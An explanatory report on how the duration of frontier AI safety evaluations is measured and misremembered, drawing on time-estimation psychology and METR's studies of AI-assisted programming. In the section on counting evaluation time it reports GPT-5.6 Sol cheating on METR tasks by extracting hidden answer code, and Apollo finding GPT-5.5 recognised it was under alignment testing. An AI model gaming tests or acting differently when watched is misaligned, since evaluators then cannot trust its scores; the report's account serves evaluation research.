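# Records of how long AI safety work took, and their effect on testing schedules

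## What counts as the length of a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves in harmful ways. Companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, run many of these tests before releasing a new one. They also do red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Most of this work has to happen before the release date. To decide how much time to allow, a lab can look at how long the previous round took. That length depends on when people start and stop counting, so two people can honestly describe the same evaluation as having lasted eight days or thirty-three.

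### From the first test to the system card

Much of the work comes before testers use the model. They first work out how a model might contribute to serious harm, often with biologists or security specialists, and then write tasks to test whether it has the abilities involved. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tries to finish nearly all of this early. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its staff write, review and approve the experiments, and even draft the results report, before they start setting up the model. They do this because outside testers often have little time before a release.

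Preparation also has to happen again, because tests wear out: once every new model scores near the top, a test no longer separates them. OpenAI met this problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It rebuilt a collection of machine-learning competition problems, keeping the most informative ones from 2024 and replacing others with problems from 2025 and 2026, as it explained in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results.)

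Testers then receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, and often they receive several. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes evaluating multiple versions during training and making the final judgment on the release candidate, taking into account the trend across earlier versions. A single round of testing also has phases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of common practice from an association of AI companies, lists automated runs, manual runs, technical analysis, expert review and sometimes a further attempt to draw out abilities that the first attempt missed. The slowest studies use human subjects, who try a task with and without the model's help. Companies may skip these studies for models that do not advance the frontier.

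A log of when the tests ran misses the work needed to turn finished runs into a result. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures how well models work on their own, tried to estimate the longest software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length measured in human working hours (METR, 2026). The model kept cheating, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. These hours describe the model's ability, not the time METR spent on the evaluation, which included finding the cheating and deciding what to do about it.

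Apollo Research, another outside tester, had a similar experience with GPT-5.5. It tested whether the model would deliberately score badly when high scores might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), Apollo's staff then read the model's written reasoning and found clear signs in 52% of those samples that it suspected an alignment test. The reassuring scores therefore had to be interpreted more carefully.

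Red-teaming happens alongside other testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on types of evaluation distinguishes it from ordinary capability tests by how closely testers imitate a particular attacker. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also separates red-teaming, which attacks specific safeguards, from "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists try out their own scenarios and grade how much the model helped. A lab that logs only its red-teaming hours may therefore leave out the specialists' time.

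When testers find a weakness, developers change the model or its safeguards, and someone has to test again. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI checked that attacks from earlier testing periods no longer worked and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. The results then have to be written up, and outside testers may also need permission to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

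Several groups share the work of evaluating a model, and each may measure its length differently. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations of Claude Opus 5. Labs also hire experts and give access to outside organisations, some of them paid. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations. Government institutes also test models. In 2024 UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 during what NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* calls "a limited period of pre-deployment access", which could mean three days or two months. It is not always clear who counts as a tester. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and their use of the model could reasonably be counted as testing or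 not.

### Four measures of one invented evaluation

Suppose a lab asks an outside team to find out whether a new model can help with cyberattacks. The dates and hours below are made up. Monday is 1 June, and everyone works eight hours a day on weekdays.

| Dates | What happens | Testers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 June | Two testers write and check the tests | 160 |
| 15–17 June | A checkpoint arrives. Three testers run the tests, discover a setup fault and throw the results out | 72 |
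| 18–22 June | The team waits for a newer checkpoint | 0 |
| 23–26 June | The newer checkpoint arrives. Three testers run the tests and analyse the results | 96 |
| 29–30 June | The lab has changed a safeguard. Two testers test again, and their access ends | 32 |
| 1–3 July | Two testers spend two days writing up. The lab releases the model and its system card on 3 July | 32 |

Calendar time runs from the first day of work to the last event, including weekends and waiting. Here that is 33 days, counting both ends. The access window runs from a tester's first access to a model until that access ends or the model is released. Here it is 16 days if it ends with the testers' access on 30 June, and 19 if it ends with the release. Active testing time is the part of the access window the team spent running and analysing tests, which was nine working days. Effort is the total hours worked by everyone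 involved. The testers worked 392 hours, which doesn't include the time the lab's engineers spent setting up access and changing the safeguard.

Which of these figures to use depends on the purpose. A manager booking staff needs effort, while someone trying to set a release date needs calendar time. A figure reported without saying what it measures can easily mislead. UK AISI, for example, estimated that a light, automated set of tests takes a few days, but one to two weeks from end to end once quality checks and reporting are included. The Frontier Model Forum estimated that its middle tier of assessment, for models approaching a level of concern, takes between a few days and about two weeks from the day the testers receive the model, not counting anything the team built beforehand.

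The choice of starting date can change the measured length as much as the choice of measure. Someone who counts only from the newer checkpoint, on the grounds that it is closer to what the lab released, gets an access window of eight days.

The end date can vary too. It is usually the public release, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that labs should test for dangerous abilities before their own staff use a model widely, since thieves or insiders could misuse it long before release. OpenAI made some alignment tests a condition of internal use for Astra, so those tests had an earlier deadline. If the lab in the example had opened its model to all employees on 29 June, the testers would have had 14 days of access before then. Testing can also continue after release. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September and revised its scores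 on a health benchmark on 22 September, after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. Either date could count as the end of that evaluation, depending on the convention used.

Two evaluations of the same length can also involve different amounts of work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) treats the time frame as one part of the access a lab grants, separate from how deeply testers can examine the model and what the lab tells them about it. For simplicity, the paper assumes constant staffing, so that a longer window means more expert hours. That assumption fails if a lab or tester assigns six people instead of three. The extra people may help with reading transcripts, but they do little for a team that is waiting for a checkpoint.

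Reporting standards have so far concentrated on the budget given to the model under test. In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report turns, tokens (the units of text a model processes), attempts and retries, wall-clock time and computing cost. The list omits staff hours and the dates on which people worked, so an evaluator could report every item without telling the next planner how long the evaluation took.

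### How a record goes wrong

Even with an agreed measure, a record can be wrong in several ways, and the invented evaluation gives a sense of their size.

- The team omits failed runs. If it keeps only the results it used, 15–17 June disappears, active testing time falls from nine days to six, and effort falls to 320 hours.
- The record leaves out preparation. Effort drops to 232 hours and calendar time to 19 days.
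- Someone treats a later checkpoint as the start, which halves the access window. This is an easy mistake to make from published documents. Anthropic, for example, notes that the results in its Opus 5 card come from the final version of the model unless it specifies otherwise.
- One record counts waiting and another does not. The team spent three working days with nothing to test. Those days belong in calendar time and not in active testing time, and a figure that mixes the two is hard to use for either purpose.
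- The scope changes midway. Suppose the plan had four sets of tests and the team dropped one on 24 June. The second run still took four days, but for three sets; at that pace the full plan would have needed more than five.
- People round. Sixteen days of access becomes "two weeks", and so does nine working days of testing, after which nobody can tell which one the speaker meant.

Leaving out failures or preparation, or counting from too late a starting point, makes past work look shorter than it was. Waiting, changes of scope and rounding can make the recorded time either too long or too short, so a careless record is not always an underestimate.

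A figure that leaves out preparation time may be a good guide if the next round can reuse the same tests, but it is misleading if the new model needs new ones. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. A schedule copied from a round that had its tests ready could therefore leave the next team without time to build the tests it needs.

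### From a low figure to a short test

Charnock and colleagues also report that outside evaluators often get days with a model rather than weeks. One possible explanation is that people record or remember past safety work as shorter than it was, and therefore schedule too little time for the next round. Testing is then compressed, meaning that testers have less time than the planned tests need, so they cut or simplify some tests or leave them until after release. This explanation is plausible, but it has three steps, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

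To show that records or memories understate how long work took, a researcher would have to compare them with a time-stamped log of the same work, using the same measure and the same start and end. If the start and end differ, the comparison can't show an error. A manager who recalls "about a week" for the hypothetical evaluation may be misremembering, or may be accurately recalling only the eight days with the newer checkpoint. Psychologists have made such comparisons for other kinds of task, but no lab or outside tester appears to have published one for safety work, so the evidence here is indirect.

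Showing that a low recorded duration led to a short testing schedule requires proof that planners used the figure. A lab could know exactly how long the last round took but still set the release date for commercial reasons and give testers whatever time remained. Planning documents could show whether planners used the figure, and so could a schedule that was lengthened after someone corrected the record.

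A short schedule does not always cut testing short. The Frontier Model Forum considers a few days of automated comparison with older models often enough when a new model is only a small improvement. Labs can also add testers, start on earlier checkpoints or move the release date. Some tests are left out for reasons other than haste. Anthropic, for example, skips some costly studies when it thinks they are unlikely to change its risk assessment. A list of the tests planned before access began, compared with the tests the team completed and its reasons for dropping the rest, would show whether the schedule limited testing. UK AISI and some companies already write down their methods in advance, though the Forum warns that evaluators often discover flaws in a design only once they are running it.

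## Experiments on how people remember task lengths

Psychologists have often compared how long people remember a task taking with how long it took by stopwatch. Most of the tasks are short and dull, such as folding paper, counting sheets or correcting spelling. The researchers want to know why people keep underestimating how long tasks will take, and they disagree about the part memory plays.

One explanation is the planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. People who commit it predict that their own task will finish sooner than similar past tasks did, even though they know how those tasks went. They concentrate on their plan for the new task and leave a perfectly good memory unused. Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed a different explanation in 2005, the memory-bias account. On their view people do consult their memories, but they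 remember past tasks as shorter than they were, so their predictions come out short as well. (This is a mistake about length, unlike hindsight bias, which is a mistake about how foreseeable an outcome was.)

The two explanations call for different remedies. If planners ignore how long past tasks took, someone should prompt them to think about it. If they misremember, they need a written record, because thinking harder will only repeat the error.

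### Plans in place of memories

Much of the evidence for neglect comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), which reports five studies of university students. In the first, 37 students predicted when they would hand in their honours theses. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but those who finished took an average of 55.5. Four more had still not finished when the researchers stopped checking two semesters later. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished by then.

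The researchers had students say their thoughts aloud while estimating when they would finish a school project. About 71% of those thoughts were plans for the project. Only 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about things that might go wrong.

Another study tested whether thinking about past assignments would make predictions more accurate. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks and divided them into three groups. The control group only predicted when they would finish. On average, they predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first described how they had done on similar assignments, and said they usually finished about a day before the deadline. They then predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3, so remembering hardly helped. The third group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how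 that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

The exercise seems to have removed the bias by leading students to predict later dates, but it did not make predictions more accurate for individual students. Counting early and late predictions alike, the typical error was 1.9 days in the third group and 1.8 in the control group.

Students also found reasons to discount past experience. Those who finished the tutorial late rated the causes as more temporary, and more specific to that assignment, than on-time students rated the causes of finishing on time. A tester might reason the same way about a setup fault that delayed the last round by three days.

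These results support neglect of past experience, though the talking-aloud evidence is weaker than it seems. In the tutorial study, students with a two-week deadline predicted 7.9 days and those with a one-week deadline predicted 3.9, so the deadline clearly influenced them. Yet only about 4% mentioned it when they listed their thoughts. Past experience could also have influenced them without being mentioned. Better evidence is that students' accounts of when they usually finished did not correlate with their predictions in any of the three groups. Those accounts were not too optimistic either. According to Buehler and colleagues, students who had applied their usual pattern would have predicted dates that were much too late.

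### Finishing dates and working time

The tutorial took about an hour, so a student who wrongly expected to finish it in five and a half days had mostly misjudged when they would get round to it. Someone could make this mistake even if they remembered perfectly that such tutorials take an hour.

Griffin and Buehler published a reply to the memory-bias account in 2005, and a distinction they have drawn since then limits how much that account can explain. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) separates the time people spend working on a task from the time at which they finish it. The finishing time also depends on interruptions, competing work and procrastination. People underestimate it more readily than they do working time, and a bias in one does not imply a bias in the other. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a book on how people estimate projects, similarly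 distinguishes hours of work, the date of completion and the number of days from start to finish.

The thesis and tutorial studies concern finishing dates, while Roy and Christenfeld's experiments concern working time, so each side's best evidence is about a different quantity. For a safety evaluation, this is roughly the difference between calendar time and effort.

### The origami experiments

In 2007 Roy and Christenfeld reported two experiments in which students folded paper rabbits. The experimenters asked them to remove their watches, on the pretext that they would be working with their hands, and secretly timed them. In the first experiment 45 students each made three rabbits. Before they began, 23 of them looked over the instructions and predicted how long the task would take, while the other 22 estimated afterwards how long it had taken.

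To compare errors across tasks of different lengths, the researchers used the logarithm of the estimated time divided by the actual time:

log(estimated / actual)

A score of zero means the estimate was exact, a negative score means it was too short, and a positive score means it was too long. The published figures fit base-10 logarithms, so an estimate of half the true time scores −0.30 and an estimate of double the true time scores +0.30. Unlike a percentage error, this measure treats halving and doubling as equally large errors. It also keeps a few very long guesses from dominating the average.

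| Group | Median estimate | Median actual time | Estimate / actual | Log of that ratio | Mean log reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled afterwards | 10.0 min | 13.5 min | 0.74 | −0.13 | −0.154 |
| Predicted beforehand | 20.0 min | 11.0 min | 1.82 | +0.26 | +0.096 |

Students who had just finished the origami task remembered it as about a quarter shorter than it was, while students who had yet to start thought it would take much longer than it did. These overestimates are hard to reconcile with the planning fallacy, because Kahneman and Tversky had suggested that people underestimate most when a task seems unique, and most of these students had little or no experience of origami.

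The novices' predictions were too long by both measures in the last two columns, but the size of the error is less certain. The columns need not match exactly, since one comes from group medians and the other averages each person's own score. They are close for the students who recalled but far apart for those who predicted, where the medians imply an overestimate of 82% and the reported mean implies one of about 25%. A misprint in the mean seems unlikely, because the printed value and the paper's other statistics reproduce the reported test of the difference between the groups (t = 4.89), whereas a mean of 0.26 would give about 5.25. Rounding may have contributed to the gap, because a number of students predicted exactly 20 minutes.

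The second experiment tested whether experience would turn overestimates into underestimates. The 544 students each made one, three or nine rabbits. Some then estimated how long that had taken, and others predicted how long three more would take. In half the conditions, students spent ten minutes on unrelated tasks, such as reading the Gettysburg Address, before giving their estimate.

Among students who had made three rabbits, memories averaged about 13% too short (−0.06 on the log measure) and predictions about 7% too short (−0.03), a difference that was not statistically significant. Practice had a clear effect on memories and predictions taken together, which were about 8% too long after one rabbit, 9% too short after three and 22% too short after nine. The delay increased the underestimate from about 4% to 11%, but it explained less than 1% of the variation between students, and the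 researchers warned that the effect might not matter in practice.

Experienced folders made more consistent but also more biased predictions than novices. They missed by 1.4 minutes on average, compared with 2.9 for novices, though this was partly because they folded faster and so had less time to misjudge. An experienced person's estimate may therefore be useful, as long as someone knows to lengthen it.

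Students underestimated both how long the task had taken and how long it would take next. This is consistent with the memory-bias account, but it is harder to show that one error caused the other. Students who had made three rabbits had spent about nine minutes on them, and their next three took less than five. Those asked to recall the first three put them at roughly eight minutes. Reusing that figure would have made their predictions far too long, yet the predictions were slightly too short. The students must have allowed for getting faster, and perhaps allowed too much. Roy and Christenfeld listed an exaggerated sense of one's own improvement among the possible causes. Faulty memory may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of overestimated improvement.

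### Why some tasks shrink in memory

One theory is that people judge a past task's length partly by how much of it they remember. With practice, separate steps merge into a few familiar ones, leaving less to remember, so the task seems shorter. This would explain why the students who had folded nine rabbits underestimated most.

Task length also affects how accurately people estimate duration. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) examined tasks lasting one to fifteen minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks under two minutes and underestimate longer ones, both in memory and in prediction. The same pattern for remembered times had been known since the nineteenth century as Vierordt's law.

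*Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration* (Roy, Christenfeld and Jones, 2012) found that people who watched a task misjudged its length in the same direction as people who did it. Students sat in pairs, and a coin toss decided which of them would work while the other watched. Some pairs were given 250 sheets of paper to count, which took a median of 6.8 minutes; the median estimate was 5. Others were given a page of text to check for spelling, which took a median of 3.8 minutes; the median estimate was 4.1. The researchers concluded that the bias comes from how people store the task in memory and has little to do with their involvement in it. If so, people who remember their own tasks as shorter than they were probably don't do so because they like to think they work quickly.

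This seems to conflict with the last of the 1994 studies, in which observers predicted that other people would finish later than they actually did. But those observers were judging when an absent stranger would finish an assignment, so they had reason to wonder whether the stranger would put it off. That question doesn't arise when watching someone count paper.

In *Prospective and retrospective duration judgments*, Block and Zakay (1997) reviewed 20 experiments and found that people who knew in advance that they would have to judge a duration gave longer and less variable estimates than people who were asked unexpectedly. Testers who expect to report their hours may therefore remember them better, even without consulting a log.

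### Supplying the true time

If people mispredict how long a task will take because they misremember how long similar tasks took, correcting their memories should make their predictions more accurate. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) tested this in three experiments in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*. In two of them, students learned how long they had actually taken on an earlier paper-counting or essay-writing task before they predicted the time for a similar one. In the third, people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades were told the average time that others had taken. Predictions became more accurate in all three.

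This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants labs to keep time records, and the third experiment suggests that a record of someone else's work can help too. It does less to settle the theoretical dispute, because a person who had been ignoring the past would also predict better after an experimenter showed them the correct duration.

Later experiments did not reproduce the benefit. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* (2018) reports three experiments in which psychologists at Bournemouth and Saarland universities brought students in for two sessions a week apart. In the first session, some students formatted an essay on a computer and others built a toy castle. In the second, everyone formatted that same essay. In one of the experiments, the researchers told only half the students exactly how long their first task had taken. Knowing the time made no significant difference to the bias.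 With 80 students spread over four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support the idea that an accurate figure is enough.

In another of the experiments, all the students learned how long their first attempt had taken, and some had to recall that time just before making their second prediction. Their recall was accurate, with a correlation of 0.97 between recalled and true times. But among those about to format the same essay again, the recalled time was almost unrelated to the prediction. They apparently made little use of what they remembered, much as Kahneman and Tversky had supposed.

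The 2018 researchers emphasised instead that predictions were less biased when the two tasks were the same, and suggested that students had learned from their first mistake. The averages from the feedback experiment suggest a simpler explanation, that practice mainly made the work faster and so brought it closer to the prediction. Students who had already done the essay predicted 23.6 minutes for it, almost the same as the 24.3 predicted by those who had built the castle. But the practised group took 22.7 minutes and the others took 31.4.

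### Anchors

A third explanation is that people anchor on the length of the task they have just done and do not adjust it enough for the new one. Their prediction can then be wrong even if they remember the earlier length exactly.

Three experiments in *The role of prior task experience in temporal misestimation* (2007) support this. People who had just done a longer task overestimated a shorter one if it called for similar mental steps. People who had just done a shorter task underestimated a longer one, whether or not the steps were similar. The castle builders in the first 2018 experiment also underestimated a longer task. The experimenters told them exactly how long the castle had taken, and a week later they predicted a similar time for the essay, which took almost twice as long.

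Anchors also affect how long people remember a task taking. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, had 381 people hear a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire online. They then estimated how long each part and the whole session had lasted. Their estimates for the parts added up to about 19% more than the actual time, while their estimates for the whole session were about 15% too low, even though each person gave all four answers in a row. The first answer also affected later ones. People who estimated the news report first, which they tended to overestimate, gave longer estimates for the whole session.

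In a further study, the same researchers told people the correct length of the first of several short films. This changed the pattern of errors in the remaining estimates but did not make them accurate. A lab that logs its automated test runs and asks staff to remember how long everything else took could have the same problem, and its total may depend on which phase it asks about first.

### From paper rabbits to safety evaluations

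Nearly all the experiments on remembered working time used tasks that took a few minutes, or about half an hour for the essays, whereas safety evaluations last days or weeks. People seem to underestimate longer periods too. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* cites work by Christopher Burt and Simon Kemp in which people remembered events from their own lives, and public events, as briefer than they were. But the two-minute crossover in the 2008 experiment does not establish that people underestimate all longer tasks by some fixed proportion, because the tasks in that experiment all lasted fifteen minutes or less.

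A student who has just folded a rabbit is unlikely to have forgotten folding the ears, but a tester looking back over three months may well have forgotten a failed run or two days spent waiting for access. Such gaps would shorten the remembered time further. However, if people judge length by how much they remember, an evaluation with many faults and changes of model could seem longer in retrospect than it was. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

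The experiments suggest that the kind of evaluation matters. Underestimation is most likely for the routine parts, such as automated tests that the same people have run many times. A first-of-its-kind evaluation resembles the origami task before anyone had tried it, and its planners may allow too much time. They may also allow too little, since a new evaluation can go wrong in ways that folding paper cannot. Novelty alone is therefore no reason to assume an underestimate. The greater danger may come when a team plans a full round of testing just after finishing a light one, because the time the light round took is a low anchor even if the team remembers it accurately.

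Teamwork adds a further complication, because the origami students worked alone and experienced the whole task, whereas in an evaluation one person may write the tests, another run them and a third deal with the lab. There is little evidence here on groups. Buehler and colleagues mention a 1970 study by Kidd in which engineers consistently underestimated how long teams of technicians would need to overhaul power-station equipment, and they caution that group judgments are often more extreme than individual ones. Asking a manager who watched the work is not much of a safeguard if observers share the workers' bias. Asking the most experienced tester how long a newcomer will need is not much of a safeguard either. Roy and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Hinds in which people who had learned to use a mobile phone or build a Lego model underestimated how long a beginner would take, and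 also how long they had taken as beginners themselves.

A lab may also want to finish early, which the students folding rabbits had little reason to care about. The same paper describes a study of people filing their taxes. Those who expected a refund predicted earlier filing dates than the others did, but filed no earlier. Wanting the money was enough to make their predictions earlier, with no obvious need for a false memory.

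The biggest difference is that testers have dated records. Experimenters took the students' watches away, but an evaluation leaves emails, access logs and a release date, which anyone can use to reconstruct the access window. People have more room to misremember active testing time and effort, which leave no such record unless someone logs the hours. The memory experiments are also most relevant to those quantities, which are the closest to working time.

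The invented cyberattack evaluation had an access window of 16 days. If the laboratory biases carried over in full, the 13% error of students recalling three rabbits would shorten that to about 14 days, and the 22% error after nine rabbits would shorten it to about twelve and a half. Counting from the later checkpoint gives eight days, so a disagreement about when testing began could distort the record more than memory does. The gap between plan and outcome can also be larger than these memory errors. The thesis students' predictions were 39% too short, and although the two tasks are hardly comparable, a memory error of the size Roy and Christenfeld measured would leave most of that shortfall unexplained.

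## Timed trials of work done with AI tools

In 2025 METR timed experienced programmers doing their ordinary work, and asked them before and afterwards how much AI tools sped them up. Their tasks took hours rather than minutes, and were more like a safety evaluation than folding paper is, since testers also write and debug code and now hand some of that work to AI. But the programmers had to judge how much difference a tool had made, and a person can get that badly wrong even if they remember correctly how long every task took.

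### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They usually recorded their screens, and afterwards they reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. They finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. On the 136 where they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

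The researchers expressed the effect of AI as a percentage change in task time:

S = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

A negative number means that AI saved time.

| Who judged the effect of AI | Change in task time |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, forecasting | −38% |
| Developers, before each task | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
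| Measured | +19% |

Simply dividing one average by the other would have given a slowdown of 34%. By chance, though, the tasks assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the forecasts developers made before the coin toss. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The coefficient β therefore compares times with and without AI for tasks with the same forecast, and the 19% figure comes from it.

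The developers never did the same task both with and without AI, so their later estimates of its effect compared the time they had spent with a time they had to imagine. If a task took two hours with AI, a developer who thinks AI saved 20% must believe it would have taken two and a half hours without, but the measured effect implies about an hour and forty minutes. The developer may be right that the task took two hours and wrong only about how long it would have taken without AI.

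Faulty memory could produce the same mistake, but the memory-bias account is too simple to explain it. If developers remembered all their tasks as 20% shorter than they were, the error would cancel out when they compared the AI tasks with the others. To explain the whole gap, they would have had to underestimate the AI tasks by about a third relative to the others, which is more than the students who folded nine rabbits underestimated theirs. AI tasks might have felt shorter because some developers found them less effortful and because they involved slightly more idle time, as the screen recordings showed. The trial can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the final question was about AI's effect, not how long particular tasks had taken.

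The measured slowdown came from the times the developers reported for each task, although they described a speedup when asked for their overall impression. Becker and colleagues checked the reported times against the length of the screen recordings and found almost the same slowdown with both measures on the same tasks, 24% and 25%. This shows that the reporting didn't favour one condition. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of individual entries, some of which may have been far off.

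This is good evidence for keeping a log even when the people doing the work are experts and feel sure of the answer. They were better at judging how long tasks would take than how the tool would affect that time. Their forecasts correlated reasonably well with the time tasks took, at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it.

A similar mistake could easily make a testing schedule too short. The invented cyberattack evaluation had nine working days of active testing. A planner who believed that AI would cut this by 20% would allow about seven days, but if AI added 19%, the team would need almost eleven. Those percentages come from early 2025 and from programmers working on large, old codebases they knew intimately, so planners should not apply them to the agents of late 2026 (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps largely by themselves). But people who had used the tools for weeks were wrong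 about whether the tools sped up or slowed down their work, and that finding may well remain relevant after the tools change.

### A second trial and its minus signs

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February and explained why it did not trust them.

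| Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR called the two newer results "speedups" of −18% and −4%. The figures are changes in task time, as before, so a negative number means the work took less time. At −18%, the estimate for returning developers, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 82 minutes with it. Both confidence intervals include zero.

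The notation seems to have confused some readers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the returning developers' estimate as "essentially unchanged", perhaps because −18% looked like another slowdown. Other readers correctly understood it as a speedup but overstated the result. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objected to posts announcing that METR had found an 18% productivity boost.

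METR worried most that the trial was losing the developers and tasks that AI helped most. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

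If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and the developer submits only the second five, the trial finds no effect. For this reason, METR thought the true saving was probably larger than its estimate. It also believed that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin toss assigned them to be done without AI, and one finished no such tasks.

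Timekeeping had also become harder. Developers in the first trial mostly worked alongside one AI tool. By the second, some gave an agent a task and worked on something unrelated while it ran, and they told METR that they had difficulty saying how long the first task had taken. METR considers the recorded times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Asking developers to write down their hours after each task had exposed the false impression in 2025, but this method was starting to fail because some developers now worked on more than one task at a time.

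### Asking people instead

Surveys don't require people to work without AI, but they again rely on people's own beliefs about how much it helps. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. The median estimates of how much more *value* they produced with AI were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

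METR had expected the speed figure to be higher, because people take on extra tasks when AI makes them quick. In its example, someone spends 10% of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. Measured by speed, that week contains 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks of work, even though the website may hardly matter and the other tasks went no faster. The same could happen in an evaluation. A tester might have agents write hundreds of extra test questions that no one would have written by hand, and feel several times as productive, while the tests that decide the release take as long as before.

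Looking back, survey respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025. They put it at 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR found the first figure consistent with the gain of about 32% that developers perceived in the 2025 trial. However, 32% seems to match the gain those developers forecast before the trial, since they expected a 24% cut in time, which makes work 1.32 times as fast. After the trial, they believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI tools, but their measured speed was 0.84 times their speed without them.

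This does not show that the respondents misremembered March 2025. They were mostly different people doing different work, and value is not the same as speed. Nobody recorded their productivity at the time, so their recollection cannot be checked. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would at least let it compare their forecasts with what they later report.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that's right, learning that other people misjudged the effect can make someone's own estimates more cautious, but it's hard to know whether those estimates are also more accurate without timing the work.

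Seven people in METR's survey gave a figure of ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, which also weakens the survey.

METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. Managers may know more about the value of the work, but the paper-counting experiment gives little reason to trust them more on how long it took.

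### Human-time equivalents

When an agent does the work, a lab can also describe the task by its human-time equivalent, an estimate of how long a skilled person would have needed. This measures the size of the task, so an agent that completes a "four-hour task" may have run for ten minutes or all night.

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), grouped the tasks researchers delegated to agents by length in hours. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may not account for the whole rise.

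The size bands are themselves estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes an earlier version of the method. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded in each session, and OpenAI used the estimated time a person would need as a measure of difficulty. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. The September report describes no comparison with people timed on the same tasks, and OpenAI updated the method before making the November comparison.

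The most direct way to measure how long a task takes a person is to pay someone to do it and time them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed people with relevant expertise, and METR used the results to express the length of tasks that AI models could complete with a 50% success rate. The human baselines included only successful attempts, though a substantial share of attempts failed. A lab that used such a figure to schedule its staff would have to add time for failed attempts.

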